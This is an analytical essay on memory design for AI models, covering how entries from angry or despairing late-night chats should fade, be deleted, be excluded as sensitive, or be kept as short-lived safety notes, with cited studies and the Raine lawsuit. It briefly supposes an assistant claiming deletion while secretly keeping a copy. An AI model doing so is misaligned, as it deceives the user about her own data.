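Some products used to delay storage. The older version of Claude's memory updated its summary every 24 hours, so a remark made at 1 a.m. could take up to a day to reach other conversations. Intended or not, this delay gave some users time to calm down. The protection was weak because, by the estimate above, 17% of anger and 45% of sadness would last longer than a day, and the remark could still enter the summary if nothing later contradicted it. Claude now adds to memory as the user chats, so that delay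 is gone, and designers who want one have to add it deliberately.

### Letting entries fade

A system without a holding store can use an entry at once and give it less weight as it ages. The usual method is exponential decay, in which the weight halves after every fixed period:

w(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the entry's age and h is its half-life. With a half-life of three days, the weight of an entry written on 3 May falls to 0.5 after three days, 0.25 after six and 0.125 after nine. It drops below 0.1 after 3 × log₂10, or 9.97, days, so the system could delete the entry on 13 May.

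Fortunate Recall, the memory system by Mullick and Tüzün, gives each category of facts its own half-life, from 4 days for logistics and 6 for preferences to 19 for relationships and identity. Mullick and Tüzün set these half-lives by hand so that the right facts would outrank the wrong ones in searches, not to reflect how long the facts stay true. In an earlier version, the slowest category faded 800 times more slowly than the fastest, and facts about identity filled 64% of the top five places regardless of the question. The exact rates seem to matter little for search, since making the rate four times faster or slower barely changed which facts the system found for ten of the eleven categories. But on LifecycleBench, their own test, removing the separate rates doubled the share of stale results from 8% to 16%.

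The system treats mood as a modifier of other facts. If a user is frustrated about a work deadline, the system files the deadline under obligations and notes the frustration, which makes that category more prominent. This boost fades quickly. It is not listed among the tested mechanisms.

This works well for the deadline, which is real however she feels about it, but less well for "I'm done with her for good". The boost makes that remark more prominent during the hours when it is least reliable. After the boost has gone, the remark still has the 19-day half-life of a fact about a relationship, so its weight would be 0.69 on 13 May and would not fall below 0.1 until early July. For a judgement made in anger, the emotion should shorten the half-life of the entry itself. With a three-day half-life, the remark's weight would be 0.10 on 13 May.

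A low weight may still not keep an entry out of an answer. Many systems combine age with relevance, for example as

score = α w + (1 − α) σ

where σ is the similarity between the entry and the user's question. Suppose α is 0.1 and the user asks for a note to her sister. An old entry about the quarrel, with w near 0 and σ of 0.9, scores 0.81. A new entry about the wedding venue, with w of 1 and σ of 0.6, scores 0.64. The faded entry wins because it is about the sister. The system therefore needs a cut-off below which it removes the entry altogether, such as the 0.1 in the example.

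Entries can also last too long if the system renews them each time it uses them. In Fortunate Recall, how long a fact persists depends partly on how often the system retrieves it. That makes sense for a user's diet. But if the system mistakenly stores "estranged from sister" and renews the entry whenever it helps write another awkward note to her, the error can stay in memory long after it should have expired. For entries from a heated conversation, only what the user later says should delay expiry.

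Gradual fading is also wrong for entries tied to a date. "She's staying here until Friday" is fully true on Thursday and out of date on Saturday. "I'm quitting my job tomorrow" becomes more relevant as the day approaches and then needs checking. Mullick and Tüzün show that a weight that only falls with age cannot produce this pattern, so their system stores the event's date separately.

Some designers would object to letting stored emotions fade at all. *Memory Bear AI Memory Science Engine for Multimodal Affective Intelligence* argues that a short, neutral-sounding remark may express resignation if it follows repeated frustration, and that a system without the history would miss this. Its engine uses stored emotions to help interpret later messages. On the company's own data, the engine was 68.4% accurate, 8.2 points better than a conventional system.

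That is evidence about recognizing emotions, and it doesn't show that the remembered emotions were still accurate. In the example, if the user writes "My sister's coming on Saturday" in June, an assistant that still has the quarrel in memory may mistakenly infer dread. A history of emotions is most useful when the feelings are part of a continuing pattern, which a single night can't establish.

### Orders given in anger

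"Never mention her again" is an instruction, so the assistant doesn't need to decide whether it is true. It should comply immediately, without asking whether the user is sure. A cooling-off period would make no sense here, because the assistant would be talking about the sister while the user can't bear to hear about her. If the order turns out to be a passing wish, interpreting it narrowly limits the harm.

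The entry can be short: "Don't bring up user's sister unless she does (asked on 3 May)." It doesn't need to include the reason for the request or a description of the sister.

This entry shouldn't fade automatically. If its weight fell below the cut-off on 13 May, the assistant might ask how her sister is, and the user would have no idea why it had stopped following her instruction. That would be worse if the instruction concerned someone who had died or hurt her. Instead, the instruction should be easy for her to lift, either by saying so or by talking about her sister again. One mention should free the assistant to discuss the sister in that conversation. After two relaxed mentions on different days, the assistant could reasonably drop the instruction.

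She might also give the opposite instruction: "Remember how she treated me, and don't let me forgive her." The empathy gap is a reason for caution, since she is trying to bind her future self while angry. But people sometimes have good reasons to do this. A woman leaving a violent partner may know from experience that she will be tempted to go back, and may want a record of why she left.

In either case, the assistant should save what she asked it to save, in her own words and with the date. It can show her the record if she asks for it or wants advice about going back. It shouldn't argue against every friendly remark about the person, because she may have changed her mind for good reasons the assistant doesn't know about.

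### Demands to erase memories

A request like "Delete everything you know about my sister" is harder to handle because the assistant can't undo the deletion, and the user may want the entries back within days. They might include the sister's allergies, plans for their mother's care and a record of three years of birthday presents.

One way to protect her is to hide the entries at once and delete them later. Mullick and Tüzün's system does something similar with facts that a user has taken back. It keeps them but doesn't use them to answer questions about the present. They show why simply keeping or deleting such facts isn't enough. If a user cancels a plan to move to London, a system that has deleted the plan can't answer "What did I change my mind about?", and one that has kept it as an ordinary fact will answer "What am I planning?" incorrectly.

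The method depends on noticing when the user has taken something back, which is difficult. In the researchers' test, the system detected only 19 of 40 scripted retractions and cleanly suppressed just 2 of the 40 facts in storage. A demand for deletion is too important to leave to such background detection. The assistant should confirm its understanding, particularly whether she means the entries about her sister, the old chats or everything in its memory about her.

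Masking an entry also differs from deleting it. A user who demands erasure wants the record gone, not just corrected as it would be after they retract a plan. European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased without undue delay, with some exceptions, and that right applies even when they are upset. An assistant that says "I've deleted that" while keeping a hidden copy for a week has lied to the user.

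There are good arguments for and against a cooling-off period before deletion. The empathy gap suggests that she will overestimate how long she will want the entries gone, and a short delay does most people little harm. But the delay overrides a clear decision about her own data, and immediate deletion often loses little, because she can tell the assistant about the allergies again. A delay is also dangerous for some people. Someone whose partner reads her phone may need the entries gone within minutes, and she may sound frightened and upset, so a rule that slows down deletion for upset users would slow it down for her.

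These arguments support offering the delay and leaving the choice to her. The assistant can hide the entries immediately and ask, "Do you want these deleted permanently now, or hidden and deleted in seven days unless you change your mind?" If she chooses immediate deletion, it should comply without asking again. If she has already said "permanently" or "right now", it shouldn't ask.

If she closes the chat without answering, the product needs a default. Deleting the entries right away follows her words most closely, while hiding them for a week lets her recover them if she asked on impulse. Since she has already demanded deletion, deleting right away seems the safer default if it is clear which entries she meant. If that is unclear, the assistant should hide everything she might have meant and ask when she returns, because a wrong guess could erase years of notes she wanted to keep.

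## What to leave out, and what to keep only for safety

Some companies have the assistant store nothing about whole subjects, such as health and religion, so that users never have to demand the deletion of those entries. The assistant then doesn't have to decide how to word an entry or how long to wait before writing it. This prevents some of the worst entries a heated conversation can produce. But it does little about entries on other subjects, such as the quarrel with the sister, and if a user says "I don't see the point of going on", the assistant could fail to record a warning sign.

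### Excluding sensitive subjects

Anthropic's published rules for Claude are the clearest of this kind. By default, Claude's memory leaves out health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity and similar subjects. Users can turn on a setting that includes them. Anthropic gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude could then take into account when it suggests recipes for the week. With the setting on, Claude shows a notice each time it saves something sensitive, and it doesn't go back through earlier chats for what it left out. A few things still stay out of memory, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status.

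OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks, according to *Your Year with ChatGPT*, a help page last updated around 29 August 2026. OpenAI also warns, on its main help page about memory (last updated around 21 October 2026), that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. Both statements can be true, since training a model to avoid something doesn't guarantee that it will. The ChatGPT entries that Dash and colleagues studied included health information despite a similar policy, so the October warning is probably the better guide to what ChatGPT stores.

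There is a good case for keeping whole subjects, such as health, out of memory. A wrong entry about someone's health can do much more harm than one about their taste in music, and with this rule the assistant doesn't have to judge how long a feeling will last. The rule would also block "User suffers from depression", the worst of the careless entries from the 1 a.m. chat.

Whether a subject is sensitive has little to do with whether a statement about it will last. The last column of this table applies Anthropic's published list to four statements.

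| Statement | Sensitive subject? | Still true in a month? | Claude's default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm allergic to gluten" | Yes | Yes | Leaves it out |
| "I don't see the point of going on" | Probably | Unknown | Probably leaves it out |
| "I'm vegetarian" | No | Very likely | Can store it |
| "My sister is poison" | No | Unknown | Can store it |

The rule blocks the allergy, which is probably lifelong and could make the user ill if the assistant forgets it. It allows "poison" because a quarrel with a sister doesn't fall into a protected category. The opt-in setting would let the assistant save the allergy, but as Anthropic describes it, one switch covers all these subjects. A user who turns it on for her meal plans also permits an entry about her state of mind on her worst night.

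What gets blocked also depends on whether the software checks what the user typed or the finished entry. A filter might pass "I ruin everything I touch", which mentions no illness, but stop "User has low self-worth", which sounds more like mental health. A vague version of sentence (f), such as "User is thinking of giving up", could get past the filter either way.

In heated conversations, what an assistant excludes from memory should depend on the kind of statement as well as its subject. It should never store a diagnosis it inferred, whatever the user's settings. If the user calmly mentions that her doctor diagnosed depression in 2019, she is reporting a fact, and the assistant can store it if she has opted in. If the assistant infers depression from sentence (f), it should not store it.

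### When forgetting hides a danger

Suppose the user writes sentence (f) on Sunday. On Wednesday she opens a new chat and asks how to find someone who will take her cat for good. People who are thinking of suicide sometimes give away what they care about, so the assistant has reason to ask how she is as well as give advice about rehoming pets. If it kept nothing from Sunday, it can't make that connection and will treat this as an ordinary question about rehoming.

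*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on the death of a 29-year-old woman who had confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

A lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, alleges that warning signs built up over months. The complaint, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, and that the rate rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. It also alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline". PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death* reports that, according to the complaint, the memory feature gathered information about his personality,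 values and beliefs to personalize replies.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that other families have sued over deaths, and that their cases had reached a San Francisco courtroom by 1 December 2026.

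If the complaint's figures are right, they help explain why a system might need to look across conversations. Fewer than half of the flagged messages (181) scored above 50% confidence, and only 23 (6%) scored above 90%, so someone judging them one at a time would have found most of them uncertain. The increase in their number, at least sixfold in about four months, was much clearer, but a system can notice it only by keeping some record of the earlier weeks.

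### How quickly suicidal thoughts change

What an assistant should record depends partly on how long suicidal thoughts last. *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues, 2017) followed two groups of people at high risk. Phones prompted people in the first group four times a day, four to eight hours apart, to rate their desire to kill themselves, their intention to do so and their ability to resist the urge, each from 0 to 4.

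| | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year | 36 psychiatric inpatients admitted for suicide risk |
| Length | 28 days | Hospital stay, 10 days on average |
| Number of assessments | 2,891 | 649 |
| Ratings at least one standard deviation from the previous one | 29% | 28% |
| Participants with at least one such change | 94% | 100% |

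More than a quarter of the time, a person's suicidal thoughts had become much stronger or weaker within hours. Hopelessness, loneliness and the sense of being a burden also rose and fell. They tended to be high when suicidal thoughts were strong, but were of limited use in predicting how those thoughts would change by the next prompt. Kleiman and Nock, reviewing studies of this kind, say suicidal thoughts typically come in episodes that start quickly and don't last long.

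An entry such as "User is suicidal" could therefore be out of date within hours. Like "I'm done with her for good", sentence (f) seems to describe a passing state that the assistant can safely forget.

The comparison fails because suicidal thoughts can come back as quickly as they go. The user's calm view of the sister a week later is a good reason to drop the angry one, but for sentence (f), a cheerful message on Sunday afternoon is weak evidence of how the user will feel on Sunday night. Large swings may even be a bad sign. According to *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, researchers have linked more variable suicidal thoughts to a history of suicide attempts.

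Suicidal thoughts also have a stable part. *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?* cites a study by Hallensleben and colleagues in which changes within a person made up 25% of the variation in passive suicidal thoughts, such as wishing to be dead, and 36% of the variation in active ones, such as thinking about killing oneself. The rest came from differences between people, with some participants having consistently stronger thoughts than others. Changes within a person may account for more of the variation in the 24 hours before a suicide attempt. Kleiman and colleagues cite a study of that period in which the figure was 55%.

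All these figures are indirect evidence about the user in the example. Everyone in the table's two samples had a recent attempt or a hospital admission, and many people who type sentence (f) after a quarrel have had neither. Her meaning is also unclear from one sentence. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a systematic review of 23 studies, warns that even a single survey question may not separate passive thoughts from active ones and from intent. The assistant has to ask her during the chat, and her answer is better evidence than any inference from the sentence.

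### Notes kept only for safety

A safety note is a short-lived record of serious risk, kept apart from the user's profile and used only for safety. The main example in a consumer product is the "safety summary" that OpenAI described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026).

A model trained for safety reasoning writes these summaries as short, factual notes about earlier conversations. They cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI may try similar methods for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are not meant for long-term memory or for personalizing answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary, how much of the past to include and how long the model should consider it. When a summary is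 relevant, ChatGPT may try to calm the situation, refuse to give harmful details or suggest a safer alternative.

This separation matters because emotionally charged memories easily leak into unrelated answers, as *PersistBench* showed. If sentence (f) went into the ordinary profile, it could affect a cover letter or a holiday plan. A model writing a cover letter should never receive a safety note.

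OpenAI tested the updates on conversations it designed to resemble high-risk situations. When the risk was spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant's rate of safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within one long conversation, where no stored note is necessary, OpenAI reports gains of 50% and 16%, respectively. The updates also included training the model to use earlier context more carefully, so the notes may not account for all of the gains across conversations.

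OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points, but the gains still limit how high the starting rates could have been. If the gains are relative, a rate that grew by 39% can't have started above 72% (1/1.39), because it can't end above 100%. For harm to others, the limit is 66% (1/1.52). If the gains are in percentage points, the limits are 61% and 48%. Either way, on these deliberately difficult cases, the older version failed to give the intended safe response at least 28% of the time for self-harm and at least a third of the time for harm to others.

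The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality across more than 4,000 evaluations. They almost always covered relevant safety concerns, but were less reliable about what had happened. The factuality average could mean, for example, that about two-thirds of the summaries had a small flaw, if all scored either 4 or 5, or that about one in six was badly wrong, if all scored either 1 or 5. The second possibility would be serious, because a summary that turned "I don't see the point of going on" into "User plans to end her life" would affect every later answer that drew on it.

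OpenAI also found that in ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for everyday use, but the published tests cover ordinary chats and situations designed to look dangerous, while most heated conversations fall somewhere between the two. For example, people who are furious with a sister sometimes write "I could kill her" without meaning it. OpenAI doesn't report how often the system creates a summary from such a remark, or how ChatGPT then treats the user.

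Users can't turn off the safety summaries. OpenAI states that switching off Memory, or personalization in general, doesn't disable limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations. The same exception applies to temporary chats, which otherwise neither create nor update memories. OpenAI hasn't published how long it keeps the summaries, saying only that the time is limited. It may retain logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and its *Temporary chat FAQ* gives the same limit for safety copies of temporary chats, but that limit may not apply to safety summaries.

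Some people will reasonably dislike an assistant keeping safety notes when memory is off. A user who turns memory off before writing about her despair has made her wishes fairly clear, yet the company may still keep a record. If people learn that an assistant keeps such notes, some may stop confiding in it, including people like the woman in Chatterjee's report, who had told nobody else. But a safety feature that stops working when someone turns off personalization would fail people who turned it off for unrelated reasons, such as not wanting recipe suggestions. I don't consider either point decisive, but together they favour a note that is rare, brief and openly announced.

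Using a note "only when relevant" is difficult in practice because the note matters most when the new request looks harmless, as the question about the cat does. The system therefore has to compare every new request with the note to tell whether the note is relevant. It is probably safest to have a separate model make this comparison and pass the note to the answering model only if the note and the request together suggest danger. OpenAI hasn't explained how ChatGPT does this.

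### Advice that comes too early

The answering model may not respond well even if it gets the right note at the right time. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (Min, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tested how an assistant with memory treats people in the weeks after a crisis. The study used simulated users to avoid putting real people at risk.

The researchers started with at least six months of chat history donated by each of 22 people. They combined each history with two levels of health literacy, six everyday tones and six tones for discussing health, which produced 22 × 2 × 6 × 6 = 1,584 simulated users. With three types of crisis (suicidal thoughts, self-harm and anxiety) and three versions of each conversation, this made 14,256 runs of 60 sessions each. In the first version, nothing unusual happened. In the second, the user had a crisis at session 30 and never mentioned it again. In the third,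 the user had a crisis at session 30 and returned to it one to three times.

The model Gemma 4 31B played the assistant. Like the memory in commercial products, its memory contained dated facts about the user and summaries of recent chats. Other models then judged whether each piece of advice suited the user's stage of recovery. Someone who is no longer in immediate danger but still hurting mainly needs help staying calm. A plan for long-term care is premature then, unless she asks for one. Advice lags when the assistant is still suggesting breathing exercises to a user who is ready for next steps.

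The researchers compared the assistant's advice after a crisis with its advice in similar but calm stretches of the same conversations, to check that the assistant wasn't simply bad at timing.

| | After a crisis | Calm stretches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice that suited the user's stage | 80.6% | 85.1% |
| Premature advice | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Lagging advice, among users ready for next steps | 19.2% | 14.4% |

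Premature advice was about three times as common after a crisis, and all 22 donors showed an increase. It was most frequent (18.4%) when the user came back to the crisis, became very upset and then withdrew from the conversation, compared with 10.1% when the user was recovering steadily.

The assistant said something clinicians would call unproductive in under 2% of sessions. It more often left out something they expected, usually a follow-up question or a plan for next steps. When the user never returned to the crisis, the omission rate was 59% for suicidal thoughts and 83% for anxiety. When she did, the rates fell to 31% and 67%. The assistant apparently relied on her to raise the subject, even though it had a memory.

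Every run included the memory system, so the study can't show whether memory made the advice better or worse. It also tested only one assistant, used models as judges and didn't measure anyone's wellbeing. Still, it is the closest available test of what happens after a sentence like (f), and its results give reason to doubt that a stored record alone will lead to good timing.

Min and colleagues point out that an assistant that asks about a past crisis unprompted might reduce the risk of a relapse, or might remind someone of a night she would rather forget. They caution against treating the omission rates as a reason to intervene more by default.

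### Putting the present first

Stored history can also make an assistant take a warning too lightly. After a few bad nights, its memory might include "User often despairs after family quarrels and feels better the next day". Even if that note is accurate, it could lead a model to treat sentence (f) as routine when it isn't.

*From Personalization to Therapeutic Continuity*, a paper in *JMIR AI* by Jewell, McAlister and colleagues, divides a mental health system's memory into events, recurring patterns, stable background and the user's current state. It proposes that the current state take priority over the other three when the user is in acute distress. In the paper's example, a woman who cares for an ill parent tends to withdraw under strain, and the parent has just gone into hospital. If she says she is tired, the system uses all of that history and asks how she is coping with caring for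 her parent. If she expresses hopelessness or an intent to harm, the system turns to crisis support and gives her history less weight.

The priority grows with how specific and severe the signals are, and ordinary distress shouldn't stop the assistant from using the history. If the user in the example writes that her sister's visit has worn her out, the assistant can still use what it knows about the family. Jewell and colleagues leave the exact thresholds to each product and its clinical advisers. They also list ways their rule can fail, including missing acute distress and treating ordinary distress as an emergency.

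The proposal is untested, and several of its authors have professional and financial ties to Yuna, the mental health product they use as an example. The principle is sensible and matches how crisis services work. It doesn't help with the question about the cat, though, because that message shows no sign of distress, and the assistant could learn of it only from a record of Sunday. By default, Jewell and colleagues would discard the current state when the session ends, but they allow a system to keep part of it if there is an explicit reason and a separate set of rules. A safety note is a reasonable use of that exception.

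### What to do with "I don't see the point of going on"

Before deciding what to save to memory, the assistant should respond to the user's sentence by asking her plainly whether she is thinking of suicide. If she is, it should help her reach a crisis line or someone who can be with her.

The system should not add "depression", "suicidal", "low mood" or anything else from the sentence to her ordinary profile. Whether it writes a safety note should depend on her answer.

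| Her answer | Safety note |
| --- | --- |
| She is thinking of suicide | Write one, including any help she agreed to seek |
| She doesn't answer, or writes "forget it, I'm fine" | Write one that includes her reply or the lack of one |
| She explains that she meant something else, such as staying in her job | Write nothing |

Not writing a note in the third row carries some risk, because people in danger sometimes hide it. But noting every use of a phrase like this would create records about many people who were only tired of their jobs. If she shows further signs of danger, the assistant can ask again and write a note then.

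For the second row, the note could read: "Sunday 3 May 2026, 1 a.m. User wrote 'I don't see the point of going on.' Assistant asked whether she was thinking of suicide. She replied 'forget it, I'm fine.'" The note leaves out any diagnosis, any guess about what she intends, and the quarrel. In an ordinary entry, "just after a quarrel" gives a later model a useful reason to doubt what she said, but here that doubt could lead the model to dismiss a real danger.

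The assistant shouldn't delete the note because of a calm message the next day, given how quickly suicidal thoughts return. But keeping it indefinitely would make it the permanent label that the profile was meant to avoid. Thirty days would be a workable starting point, which means deleting the note on 2 June unless she shows new signs of danger. Using the note shouldn't postpone its deletion. No study supports exactly thirty days, and clinicians should set the actual period.

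When she asks about the cat on Wednesday, the assistant should receive the note. It should answer her question, since she may be moving to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and ask how she has been since the weekend. If she asks for a spreadsheet formula on 12 May, the note should be left out of the prompt. It should be deleted before she asks for the wedding notes in September.

Before the chat ends, the assistant can let her decide about follow-up by asking, "Would you like me to check how you're doing next time?" If she agrees, the system can store that as an ordinary instruction, "Ask user how she is in the next conversation", without the reason. If she declines or has already left, the assistant shouldn't bring up Sunday unprompted, but it should still respond to any new sign of danger.

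This requires a separate store, a model that can assess risk, and clinicians to advise on both. A small company may have none of them. It should still respond carefully in the chat, but it is better off keeping no record of sentence (f) than putting it in a profile that the assistant can use in every later answer. The assistant would then miss the connection with the cat. That is a real loss and a good reason for such a company not to market its product as emotional support.

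## Showing users their entries and letting them correct or delete them

Even with good rules for writing entries, some entries will be wrong. If "User is estranged from sister" is still in memory in June, the user is best placed to say it's false, so an obvious remedy is to show it to her. Designers then have to decide what to show, when to show it, how to word it and what a correction changes.

Most of the evidence on these choices is indirect. It comes from small studies of memory controls and from medicine, where patients have been reading notes about their own distress for years.

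### What ChatGPT and Claude show

Claude lists its entries as topics on a settings page, where users can open, edit or delete each one. ChatGPT's newer memory shows a prose summary, and users can type a correction or highlight the passage they want to change.

| | ChatGPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the user can read | A summary, or a list of saved memories in the older version | Topics, each with its own text |
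| Is it complete? | No, according to OpenAI | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| What appears in the chat | Sources, under some answers that use memory | A notice for each sensitive entry, if the user has opted in to those |
| Silencing a subject | "Don't mention this again" | Editing the topic, or telling Claude in a chat |
| Chats that write no entries | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |
| Deleting a chat | Can leave a saved memory made from it | Leaves the entries made from it |

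OpenAI says ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial assistants, compared what users could see in memory with what the assistants disclosed when asked about specific attributes. The assistants disclosed more than the visible memory showed, by 34.9 percentage points for ChatGPT and 3.6 for Claude. Part of ChatGPT's gap may come from old chats, which it can also consult, but a user who relied on the summary would still miss that information.

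A prose summary also makes a wrong detail harder to find and remove. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Deltarune complained that users can no longer manage what ChatGPT remembers item by item. Suppose the summary says that the user "has a strained relationship with her family and is considering a career change". She never said either thing, but both are close enough to what she said in the 1 a.m. chat that she might not correct them. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* similarly says that users can quickly spot an error in a fact they stated themselves, but that a wrong assumption by the system is the hardest error to see.

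Claude's notices cover only sensitive subjects, which don't include the quarrel with the sister, so the user would have to visit the settings page to discover an entry about it.

A temporary or incognito chat would have kept the whole night out of memory, but she would have had to choose it before she started typing. ChatGPT also lets users lock a conversation partway through, which stops new messages from personalizing other chats but doesn't remove anything ChatGPT remembered before the lock. Claude users can't keep memory on in chat and off in Cowork, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026). To be sure the quarrel stays out of an update for her manager, she has to delete the entry or pause memory altogether.

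### What a correction changes

"Don't mention this again" suits sentence (c), because the user doesn't want her sister mentioned, at least for now, but it's a poor fit for a false entry. OpenAI says the option reduces future references to the information and leaves the original source in place. It doesn't say whether the information can still influence answers that don't mention it. If it can, ChatGPT might write the sister a lukewarm wedding note that doesn't mention the quarrel, and the user would have little chance of working out why the note was lukewarm.

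Deleting an entry is more thorough, but the chat it came from may still exist. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory completely to delete both the memory and the chat where they first shared the information, and to check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. If the chat remains, a background process that rereads old chats could write the entry again. A user's correction should therefore override anything the system later derives from older chats.

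When a user deleted a chat, Claude's older memory system removed it from its summary of past chats within 24 hours. Anthropic says that entries in the current version stay until the user deletes them individually. This suits someone who is clearing out old chats and doesn't want Claude to forget her job. But someone who deletes a 1 a.m. chat the next morning probably wants all of it gone. When she deletes it, the product could ask whether to delete the notes made from it too.

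To let users delete everything saved from a chat, the system has to know which entries came from it. *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (2026) modifies a Gemma 3 model so that its internal memory records which stored rows belong to each exchange. In one example, a user says they bought a hybrid bike and now have four bikes, then deletes that exchange. The researchers then ask how many bikes the user owns, and also ask for an unrelated phone number from the conversation. The deletion should change the bike count but not the phone number. Similarly, a user who deletes an exchange about a quarrel should not lose the note about her sister's allergies.

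### People who never open the settings

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to publish how many users ever look at their memory pages. The closest evidence is from *What should AI forget?* (2026), in which Xu, Ding and colleagues gave 15 people a prototype assistant and asked them to imagine wanting it to forget something they had just told it. Only three found the page for managing memory. Seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget, and two deleted the conversation. All 15 used AI at least weekly and had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so most people would probably be less motivated to look. However, the interface was new to them, which may have made the page harder to find.

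Some users don't know that they have memory entries to look for. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, and several believed that memory lasts only as long as the chat window. One wasn't sure that a memory function existed. Memory features were newer then, but assistants still save most entries without the user asking. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), this was true of 95% of the 7,051 ChatGPT memory updates studied.

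Facebook provides a larger, older comparison. For *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data* (2019), Pew Research Center directed a representative sample of US Facebook users to the page that lists the interests and traits Facebook has assigned to them. Of these users, 74% said they hadn't known the list existed. After seeing it, 27% said it described them inaccurately, and 51% were uncomfortable that Facebook had made it. An advertising profile is easier to ignore than an assistant people talk to every day, so the share of users who don't know about their entries may be lower for assistants. But it would have to be far lower before a company could rely on users to catch its mistakes.

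Users could instead set rules in advance. Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents in which people wanted an AI to forget something and sorted them into 15 categories, including family information, negative self-image and "emotionally vulnerable disclosure". Some people had said more than they intended while distressed, drunk or short of sleep. The researchers then built Fence, which keeps a conversation out of memory when it matches a category the user has chosen to protect. All 15 categories are on by default. This approach is especially useful for heated conversations because a rule the user chose while calm still applies when she is upset.

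Twelve of the 15 participants found this version's memory easier to understand than the ordinary version's, and ten trusted it more, but it didn't clearly reduce their mental effort. Fence also excludes whole conversations, including any useful facts in them, and one participant objected that a long-running chat can contain months of unrelated material. The best model the researchers tested caught 94% of the category labels that human reviewers had assigned, but about a third of the labels it applied were wrong.

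### When to ask

If users don't visit the memory page, the assistant can show them entries during the conversation. A user who sees "Saved: you're done with your sister" at 1 a.m. is still angry, so she can't reliably confirm the remark, but she can veto the entry. If she says "Don't save that", the assistant loses little by complying. The system shouldn't count her silence as approval. The notice should also wait for a natural pause, because someone who has just written "I don't see the point of going on" needs a reply to that without a pop-up about data storage.

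If the assistant waits a week to ask her to review the entry, she will probably be calmer, but the review may reopen the quarrel. It also conflicts with sentence (c). If she has told the assistant never to mention her sister, asking "Are you still not speaking to your sister?" breaks that instruction. Her sister, who is staying in the spare room until Friday, could also easily read the notification on a phone left on the kitchen table.

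The assistant could instead ask when an entry is about to affect an answer. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant wanted the companion to ask before using what it remembered. Another preferred to mark entries as outdated or incorrect. When the user requests wedding notes in September, she is already thinking about her family, so a question about the entry on her sister doesn't remind her of anything new. This works only if the model recognizes that the entry matters, and asking about every entry would be tiresome.

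A participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) suggested letting users temporarily block certain memories and reactivate them later, because people's willingness to revisit a memory changes with their emotional state. That would be a good option for someone who can't face an entry now but isn't ready to delete it.

A reasonable arrangement is for the assistant to let users veto entries on the night of the conversation, discreetly offer one review of the saved entries about a week later, and ask again only if an old entry would change an answer.

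### What patients object to in their records

Patients in several countries can read their doctors' notes online, and most who do like it. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* cites a US survey of more than 22,000 patients in which only 3–5% said the notes had made them very confused or more anxious. The paper found no cases in which sharing notes had harmed a patient.

Patients who have received mental health care are less happy with their records than other patients. Three surveys asked patients whether anything in their records had offended them. Bärkås, Kharko and colleagues (2023) surveyed patients in Sweden for *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, Simola, Kujala and colleagues (2026) surveyed patients in Finland for *Understanding Patient-Reported Offenses in Electronic Health Records*, and *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic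 Health Records* covers Norway.

| Country | Offended: mental health patients | Offended: other patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweden | 37.8% | 17.6% |
| Norway | 36.3% | 11.7% |
| Finland | 25.4% | 11.6% (excluding cancer patients) |

These figures may be too high for patients in general. The Finnish survey had a response rate of 0.37%, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to respond. Earlier studies found that only 8–9% took offence, but *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records* points out that those studies covered either psychotherapy notes alone or patients whom clinicians had helped select.

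The Finnish patients complained most often about errors, followed by disrespectful writing and unnecessary information. One had quit smoking decades ago but still found it listed as a risk. Another asked why a psychiatric diagnosis appears in the record even when someone only needs a plaster on their knee. An assistant would do something similar if it mentioned a family quarrel in a work email. A nurse had written that a woman with cancer cried until she was "blue in the face", and the chief doctor had the sentence removed at the patient's request.

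Notes can also upset people by understating their problems. *Sharing Clinical Notes and Electronic Health Records* describes a study of 178 people in which about a quarter had at least sometimes felt upset by their mental health notes, most often because the notes made their problems seem smaller than they were. A memory entry that calls a user's painful break with her sister "a disagreement" could have the same effect.

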